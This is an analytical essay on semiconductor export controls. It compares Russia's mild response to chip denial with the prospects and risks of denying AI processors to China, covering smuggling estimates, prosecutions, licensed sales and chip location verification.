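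The oil embargo on Japan differed from the chip controls on Russia in several ways. An oil embargo eventually stops existing ships and aircraft because they burn fuel, whereas missiles already in storage keep their chips. Russia could buy American chips at a markup through Hong Kong, but Japan had no similar route for American oil. Japan could also hope to seize oil by force. Russia could not have captured a chip industry by attacking a coalition country, because a modern chip factory stops working without foreign machines, materials and engineers. Japan's leaders also knew roughly when their oil would run out, which gave them a deadline that Russia's leaders did not have.

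Copeland's theory does not imply that chip denial caused the invasion of Ukraine either, because Russia could still buy most commercial chips freely when it attacked. Moscow knew that sanctions were likely, but Shagina and Kilcrease argue that Russian industry did not expect export controls on the scale that followed.

### Why Russia did not attack over chips

Leakage is one explanation, since Russia kept getting enough chips to build more missiles and drones than before. In June 2022 Shagina and Kilcrease predicted that without imported chips Russia could not restock precision weapons, and that low-quality weapons would increasingly shape the war. A Russian leader who believed that forecast would have faced something like Japan's choice, but the forecast proved wrong and the choice never arose.

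If leakage restrained Russia's retaliation, Russia should have reacted most strongly when its supplies were tightest. It imposed the noble-gas limits, its only response with a clear link to chips, in the middle of the period from March to July 2022, when its imports of high priority goods were lowest. It did not renew the limits at the end of the year, by which time imports had recovered. This timing is consistent with a restraining effect, but a single measure is very thin evidence, and the recovery in neon supply would also have made renewal pointless.

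The controls also work slowly, which makes a sudden reaction less likely. But in Copeland's theory, even a slow decline can lead to war if leaders are sure it is coming, so uncertainty about whether the controls would work may have mattered more than their pace.

Fighting a war leaves a country less able to start another one, but it also increases its need for whatever its opponents are withholding. Russia had few forces to spare from Ukraine, which probably helps explain why it did not retaliate against NATO. Japan, however, was deep in a war with China when it attacked the United States, and it needed oil so badly because of that war.

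Nuclear deterrence is the most convincing explanation for the lack of a direct attack. Japan's leaders could imagine a limited war that ended in negotiations. An attack on a NATO member could end in the destruction of Russia, so in the calculation above the value of war would drop from 70 to far below zero, and Russia would choose to wait even under a complete cut-off. Fear of nuclear war has also kept NATO troops out of Ukraine. Russia did not attack a NATO member even when Ukraine fired American and British missiles at Russian territory, which was a much greater provocation than chip controls. Its restraint over microcontrollers is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous chip denial is by itself.

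As far as is publicly known, Russia has not organised a campaign of sabotage against European chipmakers or threatened the ships that carry their products. Leakage explains this better than deterrence, which leaves room for actions short of open war. Much of what Russia buys through Hong Kong comes from those chipmakers, and a government has little reason to attack its own suppliers.

### If weak denial kept escalation mild

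If Russia reacted mildly because it could still get the chips it needed, supporters of the controls can't cite the case as proof both that chip denial works and that it is safe. Controls that stopped missile production might provoke a much stronger response, and four years of partial denial don't show how strong it would be.

Some parts of the embargo worked well, and they provide a limited test of whether effective chip controls provoke Russia. The processor designers Baikal and MCST lost their only manufacturer, and imports of AI servers had apparently collapsed by 2026. Neither loss led to any known threat or act of retaliation. In his November speech to Sberbank's AI conference, Putin mentioned component shortages without blaming sanctions. Effective controls therefore do not always provoke Russia. But government computers and chatbots were not essential to the war, and a shortage of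 parts for the Iskander missile would have been a much stronger test.

Weak controls carry risks too. The chips that leaked through helped Russia build the weapons it fires at Ukraine, and a longer war gives both sides more opportunities for a fatal mistake, such as a missile that lands in Poland or an act of sabotage that brings down an aircraft. If stricter controls had shortened the war, they might have lowered the overall risk even if they angered Moscow more. The size of either effect is unknown. But the fact that leaky controls caused little escalation does not mean that better enforcement would carry no risk.

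### Dependence on China as a strategic cost

Russia's most important response to the controls was to switch suppliers. It now gets about three-quarters of its high-priority goods from China, often at a high premium. This burdens Russia, but the coalition has also used up most of its leverage. Before 2022, Dutch, German and American companies could see much of what Russia bought and could stop selling it. Now the Chinese government largely controls Russia's supply of electronics, engines and machine tools.

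In 2022 Shagina and Kilcrease thought China would be a reluctant replacement supplier. Its chipmakers relied on American equipment, and SMIC, the largest of them, would probably not risk losing it for Russian orders. The two were right about advanced processors, which Sberbank has still not secured. But China could supply ordinary parts without making advanced chips or breaking openly with the United States. It only had to tolerate traders who resold Western products and manufacturers who sold their own.

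They also warned that a shared wish to avoid American technology could bring Russian and Chinese industry closer over time. The Chinese flight computers in Geran drones and the Chinese machines in Russian chip plants are early signs of this. Each sale gives a Chinese supplier revenue and experience with a customer who cannot go back to Western products, and weapons designers see how Chinese parts perform in battle. The chip controls caused only part of this shift, because bank sanctions and the loss of the European gas market would have pushed Russia towards China anyway.

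Russia's dependence on China may reduce the risk of escalation. Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in November 2022, when Russian threats were frequent, and he signed the declaration of November 2026. A Russian leader who used a nuclear weapon would risk losing the supplier his drone factories depend on. However, China has never publicly threatened to cut those supplies, and its leaders may value a dependent Russia too much to do so.

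## How far the Russian case applies to denying AI chips to another nuclear power

China supplies Russia with chips but is also the target of chip controls. The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI processors to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Russia's experience is a good guide to China's only to the extent that AI processors resemble drone parts and China resembles Russia.

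*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control AI processors. Thousands of them in one place use enough electricity to be noticed. A seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Computing power is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate several stages of production. A microcontroller clearly has only the second of these properties, that a seller can withhold it. Sastry and colleagues also accept that controls on computing power do little about small, specialised military AI, such as the Nvidia modules in Russian drones.

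### Drone parts and AI processors compared

The comparison in this table is original and does not come from the literature on AI chips.

| | Ordinary chips for Russian weapons | AI processors for China |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed | Around a hundred per drone, millions a year | Hundreds of thousands for one of the largest data centres |
| Price | Mostly a few dollars | $30,000 to $40,000 for an H100 |
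| Size | Tiny | Small as bare chips, but usually sold in servers of over 100 kg |
| Makers | Many, in several countries | A few designers; TSMC makes most of the leading chips |
| Substitutes | Chinese parts can replace many of them | Chinese processors, which are slower and scarce |
| Continued supply and service | New parts for each weapon, no service | Little service, but newer models soon outclass old ones |
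| Target's own chip industry | Weak and decades behind | Large and improving, but short of advanced machines |
| Large outside supplier | China | None |

Most rows suggest that AI processors are easier to deny, but their small size and the fact that they need no servicing suggest the opposite. The Republic of Agora (2024) argues that AI chips are well suited to smuggling, especially compared with chipmaking machines. ASML's most advanced lithography machine costs about $350 million and travels in 13 truck-sized containers. An H100 costs about $40,000, and 609 of them fit in one small freight box.

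### A year of drones and one data centre

Ukrainian examiners found 115 foreign parts in a Geran-5. Suppose Russia builds 2,000 of these drones a month, which is half of HUR's October 2026 estimate for all jet-powered drones:

2,000 × 12 × 115 = 2.76 million parts a year

If the average part costs $10, weighs one gram and takes up one cubic centimetre with its packaging, a year's supply costs $28 million, weighs under three tonnes and fits on about three pallets. Even if the parts were ten times heavier, one or two lorries could carry them all.

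For the data centre, take a site the size of Colossus 2, filled with servers that hold eight H100s and use 10 kilowatts each:

946,000 kW ÷ 10 kW = 94,600 servers

94,600 × 8 = about 757,000 processors

| | Geran-5 parts for a year | H100s for a site the size of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2.76 million parts | 757,000 processors |
| Cost | $28 million | $25 billion |
| Weight | 3 tonnes | At least 9,500 tonnes, in servers |
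| Space | 3 pallets | 470 shipping containers, at 200 servers each |
| Installed | In 24,000 drones | In about 24,000 racks, at four servers each |

About 1,250 of the small freight boxes would hold 757,000 bare processors, so bulk alone would not stop a smuggler. The bigger difference from drone parts is cost. A box of H100s is worth $24 million, nearly as much as a year's parts for 24,000 drones.

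The drone factory could tolerate a rate of seizure that would make the data centre unattainable. If customs officers seized nine-tenths of all the goods and the buyer bore the loss, the factory could order ten times as many parts for about $280 million, which is less than Russia spends on high priority goods in a month. The data centre's owner would have to spend $250 billion and find more than seven million processors for sale.

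Leakage also undermines a control on AI chips less than a control on drone parts. A small supply of the right parts can keep Russia's drone factories running, so even limited leakage would make a control on those parts nearly useless. If China gets a tenth of the processors it wants, however, it has roughly a tenth of the computing power it wants and can train fewer or smaller models. A leaky control can therefore slow the target's AI development, but it will not stop it.

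### Smuggling to China

High prices have not kept the trade small. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. The central estimate is close to the 757,000 in the example, although the smuggled chips are not all in one place.

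The researchers began with indictments and press reports, which together alleged that processors equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s had been diverted or gone missing. In simplified form, they then calculated:

total smuggled = amount alleged × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

Assuming half of the 300,000 reached China, the total is 600,000 if a quarter of all smuggling came to light, and under 190,000 if 80 percent did. Nobody knows the true rate, so Epoch AI assumed about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate calculation based on the number of Chinese dealers and their sales gave a similar result.

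About 90 percent of the alleged total comes from two cases, one involving the American server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may not all have gone to China, so the estimate could be too high. Still, large-scale smuggling is well established. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) had already concluded that smuggling was probably undermining the controls significantly.

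In March 2026, the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleged that a Supermicro co-founder, a manager in Taiwan and a broker arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy $2.5 billion worth of servers. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks in April and May 2025. The group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Security cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummy servers. No court has ruled on these accusations.

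Other cases follow a similar pattern:

- Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, describe charges from August 2025 against two Chinese nationals in California, who allegedly shipped Nvidia processors through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years.
- The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announces charges against four people in the United States. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, reports that the group used a company called Janford Realtor to send 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand.
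- Hao Global, a shell company in Texas, moved or tried to move $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some of them labelled "adapter modules", according to Dennis.
- The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to buy processors from a Californian company and send them through Thailand.
- In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that they called a senior Nvidia manager the scheme's "central figure".
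- Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers the arrest in October 2026 of a Californian company owner, over servers that prosecutors say went to China.

Chip smuggling to China uses shell companies, false paperwork and Asian transit countries, as Russia's suppliers do, but the deals are much larger. The Brooklyn network that supplied Russia averaged about $23,000 per shipment, less than the price of one H100. The servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025 were worth nearly five times as much as all the Nvidia products that Yle traced to Russia since the invasion.

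The accused also include senior people at the companies that make and sell the servers, whereas chip makers usually don't know the traders who supply Russia. Insiders can defeat a company's own checks, as they allegedly did with dummy servers. But a regulator can watch a few server makers much more closely than hundreds of Hong Kong traders.

### Licensed sales and rented processors

BIS refuses nearly all licences for chips to Russia, but the United States allows companies to sell China some AI processors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a policy that lets Nvidia sell China its H200 processor if the chips first pass through a US testing laboratory, which allows the government to collect a 25 percent tariff. Some researchers estimate that the policy would allow sales of just under a million H200s. An H200 does calculations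 about as fast as an H100, so legal sales could exceed everything smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve these sales faster.

Chinese companies could also rent processors abroad if they could not legally buy them, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes this computing power. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad and extended its licence requirement to five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the rule came out as President Trump prepared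 to meet Xi Jinping.

These policies make the Chinese case a poor test of full denial, because if China's AI companies do well, the reason may be smuggled chips, legal imports, rented processors or domestic suppliers.

### Who could supply China

Russia could buy ordinary chips from China. Miller considers China's open sales a bigger failure of the controls than the smuggling, because some smuggling was always likely. He thinks Western governments had been unwilling to use political capital to press China to stop.

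China has no supplier of this kind for AI processors. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have traders and data centres, but they can only pass on what American companies have already sold. In 2023 TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Russia cannot supply the processors either, and is looking for Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* takes Sberbank's search as a sign that export controls are encouraging a chip trade between the two countries, but China would be the seller.

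A member of the coalition could still become the outside supplier. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, the committee through which Western governments limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its controls expanded over time, which made them harder to enforce and encouraged supplier countries to depart from them. The United States has come closest to becoming such a supplier for China, by licensing the H200. TSMC has allegedly supplied China unwittingly. CSIS reports that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from it.

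China's own industry is the more likely replacement. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast by analysts who expect Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, to gain most. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, also expects the two to dominate. But market share is a poor measure of supply, because if Nvidia's sales in China fell to almost nothing, Chinese companies would have nearly the whole market even if they made few chips.

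Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up, since export controls restrict the inputs it most needs to expand. One of the inputs in short supply is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese company makes this memory in volume yet. Huawei sells processors with its own brand of it but has not said who makes it. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has brought forward its next training chip by nine months while admitting that it cannot meet demand.

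### Chips that report their location

The maker of an AI processor can check where it is, because it works in a data centre with a network connection, but the maker of a two-dollar microcontroller cannot. In the most discussed method, a server at a known place sends the processor a random number. The processor signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so each kilometre of distance adds at least 0.01 milliseconds to the round trip.

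Suppose a processor is meant to be in Singapore. If a server there gets a signed reply from it within 5 milliseconds, the processor is at most 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. But network congestion also delays replies, so a slow one does not prove that the processor is in China. The verifier therefore has to allow extra time, and each extra millisecond lets a smuggler keep the processor another 100 kilometres away. Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the processor's package, which would reduce this margin to about 260 kilometres. They have tested the idea only in simulation, and the radio could not be added to processors already in use.

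Cost is not a serious obstacle to location verification. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that a simple software system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. The higher figure would buy about 46 H100 servers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also finds the cost feasible, though "non-trivial". It recommends that one body track every processor, even when the owner changes, and that inspectors follow up suspicious results. But it warns that the method has serious shortcomings, which have received too little attention.

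Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI processors to have such a safeguard. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

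Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would accept "periodic" audits instead of electronic checks, without requiring the audits to be unannounced. This matters because the group in the Supermicro case allegedly prepared the warehouse with dummy servers before a government inspection.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a processor's location reveals little about who is using it, since one in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to using location checks against rental. It is weak against using them to stop smuggling, because they then only need to show whether the processor has left Singapore.

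AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites the servers that an Indian pharmaceutical company sent to Russia as an example of the trade that location checks might expose. The comparison transfers well because both cases involve AI processors. Location checks could have revealed that the processors had left India, if their new owners had connected them to the internet. Without such checks, US authorities have resorted to hiding tracking devices in some shipments, as Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers* describes.

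More ambitious devices could measure how much computing a processor does or stop it from working without permission. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 such mechanisms and finds that those most useful for an arms-control treaty are the least developed. Building meters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four. By then China may be making far more of its own processors, without meters.

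### Whether the controls defeat themselves

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that hardware controls are futile because companies evade them and learn to manage with less computing power. The Chinese company Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on Nvidia's H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia could then sell to China legally. Tencent saved computing power by using only part of the model for each piece of text and by storing numbers less precisely. It also divided the model efficiently among many processors.

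More efficient software reduces the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability, but it does not by itself close the gap, because American companies can use the same methods on better hardware. Gupta and colleagues therefore have a stronger case if the aim is to keep China from ever building a certain kind of AI than if the aim is to stay ahead. Even a lead may not last long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months.

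The prediction that controls push the target to build its own chip industry has mostly failed in Russia. It is much more plausible for China, which has many more engineers and companies that already design competitive chips. It is less clear that selling China more American processors would prevent China from building its own industry. The United States banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that July. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. Beijing evidently wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors even when American ones were available.

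One specialist in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* is more optimistic and argues that the United States could make smuggling negligible if it had the political will. He thinks the controls already make AI development much more expensive for China. The smuggling estimates are compatible with that, since grey-market buyers often pay 1.5 to 2 times the normal price.

Historians of the Cold War controls disagree in much the same way. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom essentially worked. *Hard Then, Harder Now* replies that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies through smuggling, espionage and third countries, and fell behind for other reasons. China's civilian technology industry is far more productive than the Soviet Union's was, so China could probably make better use of any technology that gets through.

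### How a stronger target might respond

China's known responses to the AI chip controls have been mild. The government restricted the H20, and on 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). But China has also been able to smuggle, buy and rent many of the processors it wanted. This access may partly explain its restraint, just as leakage may partly explain Russia's, so both are hard to interpret.

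China can do far more economic damage in return than Russia could. Russia's limits on neon exports had little visible effect, partly because chipmakers found other sellers. China's hold on rare earth minerals already seems to have made the United States more cautious about enforcing its controls.

Taiwan is the most dangerous difference between the Russian and Chinese cases. China might not be able to run TSMC's factories if it seized them, but a war or blockade would cut the United States off from most of its AI processors. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 25, and a war would leave them with 40 and 20. China would be worse off, but the United States would have only twice as much computing power as China instead of four times as much.

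That calculation would tempt Chinese leaders only if they thought AI would decide the balance of power and expected to fall further behind. Abiri cites a scenario in which a faster AI race leaves less time for diplomacy and pushes governments towards coercion, but the scenario is not evidence that this would happen. Chinese leaders would also have strong reasons to wait, because a war over Taiwan would wreck China's trade and could become nuclear.

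Russia's mild reaction to losing AI servers is weak evidence that another nuclear power would also react mildly, because Russia had never been a leader in AI. A government that saw AI as the key to its future security might react very differently to a cut-off that worked.
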